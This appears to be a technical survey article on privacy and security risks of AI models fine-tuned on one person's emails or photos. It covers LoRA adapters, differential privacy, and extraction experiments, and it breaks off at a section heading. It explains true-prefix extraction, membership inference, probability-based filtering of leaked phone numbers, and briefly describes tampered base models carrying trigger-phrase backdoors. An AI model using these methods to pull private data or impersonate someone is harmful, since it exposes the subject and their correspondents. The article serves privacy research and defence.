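# Security risks of AI models fine-tuned on a single person's data

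## What a single-person model is and who might attack it

A single-person model is an AI model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on data by or about one person, such as their emails, chat messages, documents or photographs. Fine-tuning starts from a base model, a general model that is usually public. Meta's Llama and Mistral-7B are common choices for text. A base model consists of weights, billions of numbers that together determine its output, and fine-tuning changes them until the output resembles the new, smaller set of data. A text model fine-tuned on one person's emails writes in that person's manner and may reproduce facts from the emails. An image model fine-tuned on photographs of someone can place their face in scenes that never happened.

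The subject of a single-person model is the person whose data it was fine-tuned on. Often the subject also owns the model and uses it to draft replies. A company may run the model as an AI double, a system that speaks or writes on the subject's behalf. Some AI doubles involve no fine-tuning and rely on a long prompt or a document search instead. Some people also build models of others without their knowledge. The security questions are how much private data outsiders can extract from the model, how well they can use it to impersonate the subject or predict the subject's behavior, and what a stolen or tampered copy makes possible.

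### What fine-tuning changes

A text model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens the subject wrote become more probable. Adjusting every weight produces a full-sized new model for each person, which takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less of both, and most personal text models use it or a close variant.

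Each layer of the model multiplies its input x by large matrices of weights. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). Where the layer used to compute W₀x, it now computes

W₀x + BAx.

The rank r is small, often 4 or 8. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model is initially exactly equivalent to the base model. Any later difference between them comes from fine-tuning. The B and A matrices for all the adapted layers make up the adapter.

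*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as its example. A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The B and A matrices that adapt it together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so adapting two matrices in each gives 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure, 4.19 million per user, for a personal adapter of this kind. At two bytes per number, the file is about 8.4 megabytes. A few hundred short emails take up well under one megabyte as plain text, so the file's size does not rule out that it contains them.

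Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can also add BA to W₀ once and store the result, so that the adapter no longer exists as a separate file. This conceals very little, because anyone who has the merged weights and the public base model can subtract the base weights from the merged ones to recover BA, apart from rounding errors.

Sui and colleagues trained adapters for many users separately and looked for directions of change that the users had in common. Thirty-two directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in the adapters of users held out from the search, while random directions accounted for under 1%. They then built a system that stores only eight numbers (16 bytes) per user and draws everything else from a shared bank. It beat full private adapters on all six of their tasks. Sixteen bytes is too little to store an email, but the tasks, such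 as tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines, depend mostly on a person's leanings rather than on facts about them. A fact such as a door code would make up a negligible part of an adapter's total change, even if it were what a thief wanted.

### How Panza turns an archive into a model

*Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe that anyone with a sent-mail folder can follow to build an email assistant that runs on their own machine. The main obstacle was that the assistant has to respond to requests for emails, but an archive contains only the emails themselves.

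An existing instruction-following model works backwards from each real email to an instruction for writing it. The model is prompted to summarize the email in one to three sentences, phrased as an order to write it, with the relevant information but without copying the text. For example, a note telling Cheryl that a proposal looks good and suggesting a talk the next day becomes an instruction to write to Cheryl, state that the proposal looks good and suggest a more detailed discussion for the next day. The base model then trains on these pairs, with the instruction as input and the real email as the correct output. It typically goes through the set three times when every weight can change, and five or seven times with adapters. The user can then type a short request and get an email in their own style.

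Nicolicioiu and colleagues used small sets of emails from nine people, between 150 and 742 emails each, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. Volunteers donated five of the sets. The other four are the work emails of Enron employees, which a US federal regulator had released.

Each pair trains the model to answer a short, plain request with a real email, and a stranger would type the same kind of request. The extraction experiments address whether strangers do get real content back. The designers list user-specific knowledge among the qualities a good assistant needs, and they mention a request for the subject's current address as one that is easy to score. A correct answer counts as success, but it leaks the address if the person asking is not the subject.

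### One adapter per user, and the alternative of retrieval

A company with many customers can keep one copy of the base model and swap in a small adapter for whoever is using it. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, built the design that later work usually compares itself with. They named it OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User", PEFT being the family of cheap fine-tuning methods to which LoRA belongs. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data and froze the result. Then they trained a rank-8 adapter for each of about 100 test users on that user's history alone, which averaged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product reviews. One such adapter takes 17 megabytes and about 20 minutes of training on a single graphics card, according to Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*.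 (Seventeen megabytes is what 4.19 million numbers occupy at four bytes each.)

Not every personalized model is a single-person model. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes designs with one adapter per user from designs in which all users share an adapter. A shared adapter mixes all users' data, so much of what follows about ownership and theft does not apply to it.

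The main alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval. The system keeps the subject's documents in a database, searches it when a question arrives and puts the best matches into the prompt. The weights stay as they were. For security this is a large difference:

- With retrieval, the operator can delete a document by removing it from the database, and can check who is asking before searching. A thief who copies only the model gets nothing personal. On the other hand, a document that reaches the prompt sits there word for word, and a careless system will quote it to anyone.
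- With fine-tuning, there is no index of what the weights contain and no way to open one email to one person and close it to another. Deleting the original from the archive does nothing to the adapter. Whoever copies the adapter gets all of it.

Retrieval looks preferable if we consider only these grounds, so the case for fine-tuning has to rest on quality. Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured style with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles real text on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.007 with retrieval alone and 0.867 after full fine-tuning. GPT-4o also scored near zero when they tested it for two volunteers with the user's email history in the prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have replaced it, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may have narrowed considerably.

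Tan and colleagues found a different advantage for OPPU. They cut each user's history down to the 100 items least related to the question at hand. On a task of guessing which paper a researcher would cite, retrieval's accuracy fell from 65.9%, which the model also scored with no personal data, to 62.6%. The adapter's accuracy stayed at 68.3%. Fine-tuning had evidently picked up habits that carry over to new cases. This makes the adapter more useful to the subject, but it may also reveal tendencies that no single document states.

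Both groups also report gains from combining the two methods, but a system that does so is exposed in both ways. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) try to contain the damage by putting everything personal, including a rank-4 adapter, in one directory of 2 to 5 megabytes per user and never letting personal data touch the shared weights. Deleting the directory then removes the person's influence, and attacks on the shared parts have no personal data to find. This argument seems right as far as it goes, though they tested the design with only four invented user profiles. The directory itself is still a small, portable package of one person's data, including the adapter.

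### What an attack consists of

All the experiments use the same few terms. Suppose the subject once wrote in an email, "The code for the side door is 4471."

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The weights store particular training content, beyond general patterns | The model gives 4471 a far higher probability than other four-digit numbers |
| Extraction | Someone recovers training content from the model | A visitor asks about the side door and the model outputs 4471 |
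| True-prefix attack | The attacker supplies the real text that came before a secret and checks the completion | A colleague types "The code for the side door is" and reads what follows |
| Membership inference | Someone judges whether a given record was in the training data | A rival holding a leaked letter works out that the model trained on it |
| Query access | The attacker can only question the model | A client uses the chat window on the subject's website |
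| Weight access | The attacker holds a copy of the weights | A thief copies the adapter from a laptop and runs it at home |

A correct completion does not prove memorization, because a capable model can guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some not. It reproduced ten-token endings of passages it had never trained on about 24% as often as endings it had trained on. They therefore ask for a comparison. Compute the probability that the model produces the suspect text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Do the same for N similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. If m of those score at least as high as the suspect, the chance of a false alarm is

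p = (1 + m) / (N + 1),

and only a small p supports a claim of memorization.

For a single-person model, the comparison texts should be other emails by the same person, because fine-tuning makes that person's stock phrases and sign-offs more likely even in emails the model wasn't trained on. With N comparison scores, the smallest p the test can return is 1/(N + 1). Holding out a fifth of Panza's smallest set gives 30 emails, so with one score per email, p can't go below 1/31, or about 3%. Emails also quote one another, and a held-out reply that includes a training email is not a fair comparison.

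Memorized text is not always extractable. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, the probability threshold for counting a 50-token passage as memorized was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for some titles. Nobody would obtain a passage that unlikely by prompting the model, but an attacker who can use the weights to compute probabilities could still confirm a guess at it. Studies also define successful extraction differently. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) splits each training text into a prefix and a suffix, and counts an extraction as successful when the output for one prefix contains information from any suffix in the set. That looser standard is probably the relevant one for an attacker who does not care which email a secret comes from.

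Extracting a memorized text proves membership, meaning that the text was in the training data. But a text can be in the training data without anyone being able to extract it, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains. Membership alone can be sensitive. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where being in the study reveals the diagnosis. Testing whether a person's data was used is pointless with a single-person model, because everyone already knows whose data it is. An attacker could still test whether the archive included a particular record, such as a certain message to a divorce lawyer.

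### The attackers

The stranger or colleague who may question the model has the least access. They have what NIST calls *query access*, which means they can send queries and receive predictions or generated text. They want facts about the subject, or confirmation of a suspicion. A colleague is much better placed than a stranger because the colleague has years of real emails from the subject, can type in real prefixes from them, and knows which names and projects to ask about. Studies that treat all questioners alike will miss this difference. Either of them could also train an imitation on a hundred emails that the model wrote, though it would presumably imitate the subject less well than the model does.

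Someone who steals the adapter has weight access, but they also need the matching base model. For Panza, this is a public download. For OPPU, it is the version that the provider first fine-tuned on the task, so the stolen adapter may work poorly unless they steal that model too. With both, the thief can query the model without limit or detection, read exact probabilities, remove any filter the operator placed around the model, and compare the weights directly with the base model's. They may want the person's secrets or their writing voice. Theft is not always necessary, because some systems share adapters between users. In *Personalized Pieces*, Tan and colleagues propose that users donate parts of their adapters to a common pool, and warn that sharing whole adapters risks leaking the donors' data.

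The company that trains or hosts the model usually has the archive, the adapter and a log of every request. It may only want to run the service, but it can reuse the data, a rogue employee can browse the data, and a court can demand it. Tan and colleagues present OPPU as a way for users to own their models and, unlike with retrieval, avoid sending their history to a central provider with each request. That holds only if training also happens where the provider can't access it, because a company that trains the adapter sees the whole history once. A company that hosts the adapter can query it at any time.

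The supplier of a tampered base model starts with no personal data but controls the file that the subject downloads before fine-tuning, or the training code that comes with it. The supplier may want the finished model to reveal its training data in response to a prompt that only the supplier knows, or to write something harmful when a trigger phrase appears. To collect any data, the supplier must still reach the finished model later, by querying or stealing it. NIST classes poisoned models from suppliers as a supply-chain attack and calls designing models that withstand it a critical open problem.

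The last attacker builds a model of someone else without consent, to pass for that person or predict what they will do. This attacker already has the training data, so they don't need to extract anything, and protections on the subject's own model don't affect them. Nicolicioiu and colleagues name this attacker in their impact statement. The emails can come from the attacker's own inbox, public mailing lists or a breach. The researchers found that 75 to 100 emails produce most of the effect, and their acquaintances accepted most of the results as genuine. They suggest digitally signing emails, which would help recipients who check the signatures. The amount of data needed is still falling. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) tunes adapters on only a few examples per user, although for benchmark tasks rather than impersonation.

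### The people who can be harmed

The subject is the obvious one. They lose private facts, and they may have to answer for messages they never wrote.

The people who wrote to the subject are in a weaker position, because nobody asked for their consent. Panza trains only on sent mail, but sent mail also contains information about other people. The instructions Panza generates name the recipient and say what the email was about, and replies often include the other person's message below. Details such as a friend's illness or a client's debts can therefore end up in an adapter. The sample personal profile that Panza's designers suggest adding to the prompt also lists the user's boss and children by name. The subject's correspondents are also the most likely targets of a forged email, since they have reason to trust the subject's voice.

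A single-person model can also put the person's employer at risk. Six of Panza's nine training sets are mainly business email. An employee who fine-tunes a model on their work account may be copying prices, contracts and personnel matters into a file that the company does not know exists. A convincing imitation of someone with authority over payments is also a risk to the company, even if no data leaks.

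Most extraction studies on text fine-tuned a model on many people's data at once, while image studies often used one person or object at a time. Leak rates from pooled text models therefore do not transfer directly to a model of one person. A leak from a single-person model is clearly worse for the subject in one respect, because the attacker knows whose data it came from. A phone number extracted from a pooled model may belong to anyone. One person's archive is also small, training passes over it several times, and the same names and addresses recur across messages. The model might therefore memorize these details more readily than a single record among a hundred thousand, but theory and experiment are needed to establish the size of the effect.

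## What theory predicts when all the training data concern one person

Privacy researchers studying language models usually assume that many people contributed to the training data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things an attacker might learn: who supplied the data and whom it describes. An attacker targeting a single-person model largely knows both in advance, so only the contents of the data are left to learn.

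### How a single subject helps the attacker

Suppose a model outputs the sentence "I start chemotherapy on Monday," copied from its training data. If 100,000 people supplied that data, an attacker needs about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000) to work out who wrote it, equivalent to the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of candidates. If the data is one person's sent mail, "I" is almost certainly the subject, and the attacker needs no more information to identify the writer. (In practice, the subject may have been quoting someone, or the model may have invented the sentence.) For the same reason, deleting the subject's name from the archive before training does not make the model anonymous.

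Facts about the subject also recur. A pool of customer messages might contain a customer's home address once, while that customer's own sent mail might contain it 40 times, in delivery instructions, invitations and signatures. Over Panza's three to seven training passes, the model would train on the address 120 to 280 times. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used 10 to 25 passes with rank-8 adapters, which would bring the total to between 400 and 1,000.

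Attackers also start with more context. Lukas and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker already has: nothing, the text around a missing detail, or that text plus a list of candidates for the detail. Szep and colleagues describe having real training text as a worst-case assumption in studies of pooled models. For a single-person model, anyone who has exchanged email with the subject normally has such text. A client who received a quotation can copy its opening sentences and let the model complete the price. If the subject uses the same wording for every client, the model may give the price quoted to a competitor. Szep and colleagues found that true-prefix attacks improved sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly after that, so an attacker doesn't need a long prefix.

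In training, the quotation's opening appeared at the start of the model's reply, but someone using an ordinary chat window can only put it in the question. The true-prefix attack therefore probably works best for a thief who has the weights and can place the text anywhere.

### How much an adapter could hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the storage capacity of models by training them on random tokens. Each token was drawn from a list of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. Random sequences share no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. If the model gives a sequence probability p, the sequence can be written in −log₂ p bits with the model's help. Subtracting this number from 704 gives the number of bits the model has stored about the sequence.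 As the researchers added sequences, the total stored across all of them leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number that training adjusts).

Morris and colleagues trained these models from scratch, updating every weight. An adapter has to work through a frozen base model, so the figure might not apply to adapters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on adapters. On a small base model of 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained the whole model. Rank-1 adapters on two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. The result depends on the set-up, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with a different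 family of small models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

A rank-8 adapter on all the matrices in every layer of Llama-2-7B has 20 million parameters, calculated from the layer sizes Savine (2024) lists in *AI Safety*. On Llama-3-8B, the base model in the Panza results, the same kind of adapter has 21 million. That is five times as many as the 4.19 million in adapters of OPPU's type, which change only two matrices per layer.

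| Bits per parameter | Where the figure comes from | Room in 21 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, whole models trained from scratch | 9.4 megabytes |
| 2.0 | Tan, Du and Feng, the low end for adapters with long training | 5.2 megabytes |
| 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, whole models in another set-up | 2.1 megabytes |

A thousand emails of 200 words each contain about 1.2 million characters, which an ordinary compression program would reduce to roughly half a megabyte. The lowest capacity in the table is four times that size, and the highest is almost twenty times. The adapter would need less than half a megabyte, because the base model already predicts ordinary English well and the adapter has to store only what the base model gets wrong.

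Smaller adapters may not be able to store the whole archive. Tan, Du and Feng found that adapters on a model's attention matrices, which relate each token to earlier ones, stored less than adapters of equal size on the other matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attention adapters stored at most 0.53 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 4.19-million-parameter adapter of OPPU's type would hold about 0.28 megabytes, or half of the compressed archive. That is still enough for every address, password and account number in the archive.

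A pooled model has far less capacity for each person. If 100,000 people share one adapter of 21 million parameters, each person's share is 210 parameters, which hold about 756 bits at the highest rate. That is about 95 bytes, enough for an address and a phone number. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize individual texts until their capacity is full, and only then start replacing these details with patterns that many texts share. A pooled adapter may well reach that point, but one person's email archive is far too small to fill a typical adapter.

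### Why room to store does not prove storage

Capacity experiments train models for far longer than anyone would train an email assistant. Tan, Du and Feng measured 3.4 bits per parameter after about 32,000 passes over the data, and the Qwen2.5 figures came after 160 to 1,280 passes. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter after showing its models each invented fact 1,000 times. Under Panza's recipe, a fact that appears in one email gets three to seven exposures.

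A model can also get much better at predicting real text, such as a person's emails, by learning the writer's habits instead of storing the text. With random tokens, storage is the only way to improve. Tan, Du and Feng demonstrated this with arithmetic. They trained a rank-4 adapter for three passes on 2,000 three-digit additions, then estimated how much it had stored about those particular sums by comparing its predictions on them with its predictions on unseen sums. The estimate was about 193 bits, while the adapter had room for 4.4 million at 2 bits per parameter. The base model could already do most of the sums, so storing them would have improved its predictions very little.

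In a second task, the researchers tested facts that a base model cannot predict by planting random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among made-up personnel records. After three passes, the adapter had stored on average 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. These averages correspond to roughly a 1 in 4 million, 1 in 180 and 1 in 6 chance, respectively, of producing the correct identifier. An email archive would therefore probably use a small part of the adapter's capacity, but door codes and account numbers are among the contents most likely to use it.

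These secrets were easier to learn than most real ones. Each was the entire answer to a short question, while a door code in an email is a few tokens among hundreds, and the wording around it changes each time. Repetition may also matter less in real documents. Szep and colleagues found that it poorly predicted leakage from hospital records, although the names there appeared only in the model's input and not in the text it learned to write. Panza trains the model to write the emails, so the planted identifiers are the closer comparison.

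A model can also store information about a text without the text being extractable, as Tan, Du and Feng point out. At odds of 1 in 4 million, asking the model for an identifier is not a practical way to obtain it. But 4.5 stored bits make the true identifier about 23 times as probable as a random guess, so a thief with the weights and a shortlist of ten candidates could probably pick it out. Similarly, Morris and colleagues could extract no training texts from some of their models, but could still distinguish those texts from others with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They found that this task, called membership inference, gets easier as the data set shrinks relative to the model's capacity. If that carries over to adapters, confirming that the archive contained a particular letter should be much easier than recovering a letter the attacker has never seen.

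### Differential privacy with the whole person as the unit

None of these estimates gives a guarantee. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much one unit of data can affect the result of training. The usual method limits the influence of each unit on every update to the weights and adds random noise to the updates. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. Let M be a training process that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ by one unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

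Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets the main limit, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Szep and colleagues set to 0.00001. The guarantee also covers anything someone later does with the result. If the weights satisfy it, so does all the text the model generates, however many questions people ask.

The standard unit of privacy is all of one person's data. For a single-person model, D is therefore the subject's archive and D′ is empty. Training on D′ returns the base model, perhaps with some noise in the adapter. To satisfy differential privacy, the finished model has to behave much like a model that never saw the subject's data.

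If ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. For example, the subject might end nearly every email with "Onwards and upwards", which the base model writes once in 1,000 emails. A good imitation would write it nearly every time, but under the guarantee the fine-tuned model can write it at most about 2.7 times in 1,000, plus δ.

Kifer and colleagues also explain this by imagining a judge who examines a model and decides whether its training used the subject's data. If the judge wrongly says yes to 5% of models that never saw the data, then with ε = 1 the judge can correctly say yes to at most 13.6% of those that did, again ignoring δ. The judge could be the subject, with unlimited time to question the model. If even the subject can't reliably tell their own model from a generic one, the model is barely personalized.

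Personalization requires a budget so large that it protects very little. With ε = 7, e^ε is about 1,097, so the limit no longer stops the sign-off from appearing in any one email. But the limit applies to the model's output as a whole. The base model would write the phrase in two emails in a row about once in a million tries, assuming the training noise hardly affects it, so the private model may do so at most about 0.11% of the time, plus δ. Each further consecutive email adds about 7 to the required budget. A habit that shows up in 20 consecutive emails needs a budget of about 138, and at that level the formula would also permit the model to recite any password in the archive.

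A pooled model avoids this problem because it can learn what many people's emails have in common without depending much on any one person's. A model trained on one person differs from its base only because of that person's data, which the guarantee is supposed to hide. No change of training algorithm can remove this conflict.

### Differential privacy with each email as the unit

The unit can be smaller, such as one email. D and D′ are then two versions of the subject's archive that differ by a single message. The model may learn a writing style that runs through the whole archive, but an attacker can't learn much about whether the archive included a particular message, such as one to a divorce lawyer.

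Protection weakens when several emails contain the same fact. By the group property of differential privacy, if one email has budget ε, a group of k emails has budget kε. Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht (2019), in *Element Level Differential Privacy*, give the version that includes δ. For an outcome that would have probability p without those k emails, the limit is

e^(kε) · p + k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ.

Suppose the model would give the subject's address in one of every million answers if no email contained it. The table shows the highest rate the guarantee allows when emails do contain the address, leaving out the δ term.

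| Budget ε per email | Address in 1 email | Address in 40 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.03 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 55 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1.6 in a million | No limit |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | No limit |

At ε = 1, the multiplier for 40 emails is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The δ term can matter even more at small budgets. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it adds 40 × e^3.9 × 0.00001, or about 2%, which is far more than the 55 in a million. Protecting repeated facts this way therefore requires a much smaller δ than is customary. These figures are upper limits, and a model may leak far less; the defence trials measure how much less.

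Treating each email as the unit therefore protects a fact less the more emails contain it, regardless of how much harm its disclosure would do. A diagnosis that the subject discussed with ten relatives gets much less than the full protection given to an old joke they made once. Quoting weakens the protection further, since a dozen replies may repeat a password that someone sent once. Lukas and colleagues describe the same weakness in pooled data, where an address circulates among a group of users. The model may hide each user's contribution well and still reveal the address.

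A larger unit can help. Kifer and colleagues mention using a month of someone's activity as the unit, which would cover a diagnosis the subject discussed only in March, however many emails mentioned it. One could also group the emails by correspondent. The model could then learn the style the subject uses with everyone, while the details of any one relationship would have the full protection. But a home address appears in emails from many months and to many correspondents, so neither unit protects it much.

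Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht illustrate the problem of repetition with a user who sends the message "Hello!" 50 times. If each message is the unit, the limit weakens to e^(50ε). They instead sort all possible data into clusters, called elements, and treat everything a user has in one element as the unit. The limit for "Hello!" is then e^ε, no matter how often the user sends it. If the subject's address were an element, its 40 appearances would count as one unit.

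This seems the best fit for a single-person model, but it is hard to apply to email. Each piece of data must belong to exactly one element, and a single email may contain an address, a price and news of a divorce. Someone would have to split the archive into smaller pieces and decide which ones concern the same fact, including those that reveal it indirectly, such as directions to the house. The noise would also have to hide the effect of 40 appearances instead of one, which is likely to reduce the model's quality somewhat. Larger elements reduce quality further, and if one element contained everything, the unit would again be the whole person.

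### If only the subject receives the model

An obvious reply is that a personal model doesn't need to keep the subject's data from the subject. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, ran into the same conflict in game theory. They wanted a mechanism that collects private information from many players and recommends a move to each. Good advice to a player depends heavily on that player's own information, which standard differential privacy forbids. Their solution, joint differential privacy, limits only what the other players receive. Let M₋ᵢ be everything that the process delivers to people other than person i, and let D and D′ differ only in i's data. Then, for every set E of possible outcomes,

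Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The subject's own model is not part of M₋ᵢ, so it can depend on their data without limit. If the subject trains an adapter on a public base model by themselves and keeps it, nobody else receives anything, and the condition holds even with ε and δ both zero. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls purely local learning "perfectly private" for this reason. The drawback is that each person has only their own data to learn from.

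Most research on private personalization tries to combine local learning with learning from others. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who each want software to label their family photos. None of them has enough photos to train it alone, but together they can train the part that recognizes faces, and each person can then add their relatives' names from a few examples. In a billboard design, the shared part satisfies differential privacy and is visible to everyone, while each person does the final step privately and without noise. Bietti and colleagues show that the privacy noise then reduces only the accuracy of the shared part, and that each person's local model can make up for some of the loss.

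OPPU has almost this structure, but the stage that trains on other people's data adds no privacy noise, so the shared model may leak data from the people who contributed to it. Making that stage differentially private would turn OPPU into a billboard design. A single-person model that starts directly from a public base model needs neither the shared stage nor the noise.

So the reply holds for a drafting assistant that only the subject uses. The subject reads each draft and decides what to send. But Bietti and colleagues say the guarantee protects user i only "so long as i does not reveal their own model". This condition fails completely if someone steals the model, and more gradually if the assistant sends replies without review, because other people then receive the model's output.

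An AI double that talks to the public cannot meet the condition, because its output is meant for other people. That output belongs in M₋ᵢ, so the whole-person limit applies again, with all its consequences for personalization. Someone who wants a faithful public double has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as one that protects each email or element separately, or rely on measures outside the theory, such as keeping sensitive facts out of the training data.

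Joint differential privacy also treats the archive as the subject's own, although much of it concerns other people. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) considers a more realistic case, in which each data owner holds records about several users. Its method hides each user's records from every other owner, but lets owners learn from their own data without that protection. If the subject is the owner, a friend whose illness is mentioned in the subject's emails has a privacy guarantee against other owners, but none against anyone who uses or obtains the subject's own model.

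## Experiments that question a fine-tuned text model

Theory limits what a single-person model could reveal. Researchers measure actual leakage by fine-tuning a model on text that contains known secrets, prompting it and counting how many secrets it outputs. Reported rates range from almost zero to over 90%. Much of this variation depends on whether the model was trained to generate the secrets or only received them as input, and on how much real text the attacker already had.

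### Phone numbers in Enron emails

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, obtained the highest rates. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on 14,500 samples from the Enron emails, each about 200 tokens long. They embedded 2,000 targets in this corpus, each consisting of a phone number and the email text before it. Half of the targets appeared once, and the rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 targets at each level. They trained rank-16 adapters on all the matrices in every layer for three passes over the data.

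The next experiment was a true-prefix attack, in which the model continued the prefix with the most probable token at each step. An attempt succeeded only if every digit was right.

| Numbers recovered, by copies of the sample in training | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |

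With 250 numbers per level, the sampling error is up to about three percentage points, so Llama's dip at four copies is probably noise. In total, Llama gave 946 of the 2,000 numbers correctly and Qwen 1,280.

An attacker who receives 2,000 phone numbers can use the model's own probabilities to help work out which ones are right. If the model has memorized a number, each digit is nearly certain given the ones before it. Seven digits at 95% each have a joint probability of 70%. If the model is making up a plausible number, most positions have several likely digits, and seven digits at 30% each have a joint probability of only 0.02%. The attacker can keep the answers with high probabilities and discard the rest.

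Al Sahili and colleagues measured how well this works with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Plain probability reached 0.906 for Llama and 0.913 for Qwen. More elaborate scores hardly improved on it. The best one for Qwen reached 0.927 but did worse than plain probability on Llama. A classifier that used only the words, not the model, reached 0.642.

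For a rough idea of what 0.906 is worth, suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An attacker who tolerates 5% of the wrong answers would then keep about 59% of the right ones. From Llama's 2,000 answers, that leaves roughly 550 correct phone numbers and 50 incorrect ones. (The same assumption predicts 37.5% for a pre-trained model on which the researchers measured 37.2%, so it is probably not far off.)

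This filtering requires token probabilities, which an attacker who has stolen the weights can compute but a chat user normally can't see. A chat user can still ask the same question ten times and check whether the answer changes, which is a cruder version of the same test.

### Whether fine-tuning put the numbers there

These results are evidence of leakage from fine-tuning only if the untuned models can't complete the numbers, but Al Sahili and colleagues give success rates only for the fine-tuned models. The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so a base model may well have trained on them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) warn in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* that fine-tuning on such data may only make it easier to extract what the base model had already learned.

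In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of only continuing it. They fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes. Then they blanked out the phone numbers and gave the models the text on both sides. LLaDA-8B filled in 28.9% of the numbers correctly, compared with 0.3% without fine-tuning, and Dream-7B filled in 35.8%, compared with 0.1%. For email addresses, fine-tuning raised the rate from 1.4% to 40.5% for LLaDA-8B and from 2.1% to 10.8% for Dream-7B.

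For these two models, nearly all of the leakage came from fine-tuning. The same is likely true of Llama and Qwen, but they trained on different data before fine-tuning. Confirming it would require running the untuned versions on the same prompts, which would take little compute.

Another doubt is that phone numbers counted as appearing once may have appeared in many other training emails. The count refers to copies of the sample, and Al Sahili and colleagues describe no check for the same number in other samples. Office workers put their number in their email signature, and replies quote the signature. Colleagues' numbers also tend to start with the same digits, so a model that has learned the company's pattern needs to memorize only the last few.

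After the same number of training passes, Tan, Du and Feng's adapter had almost no chance of producing a planted random identifier that appeared once, while Al Sahili and colleagues recovered at least a third of the phone numbers that appeared once in their data. Training settings differed between the two experiments, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless real office numbers are much easier to learn than random digits.

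The doubt makes little practical difference for the subject's own phone number, because that number recurs in signatures. The rates of 74% to 94% for repeated samples are the closest guide to it. The doubt matters mostly for secrets that occur only once and follow no pattern, such as a door code.

### Names that appear only in the input

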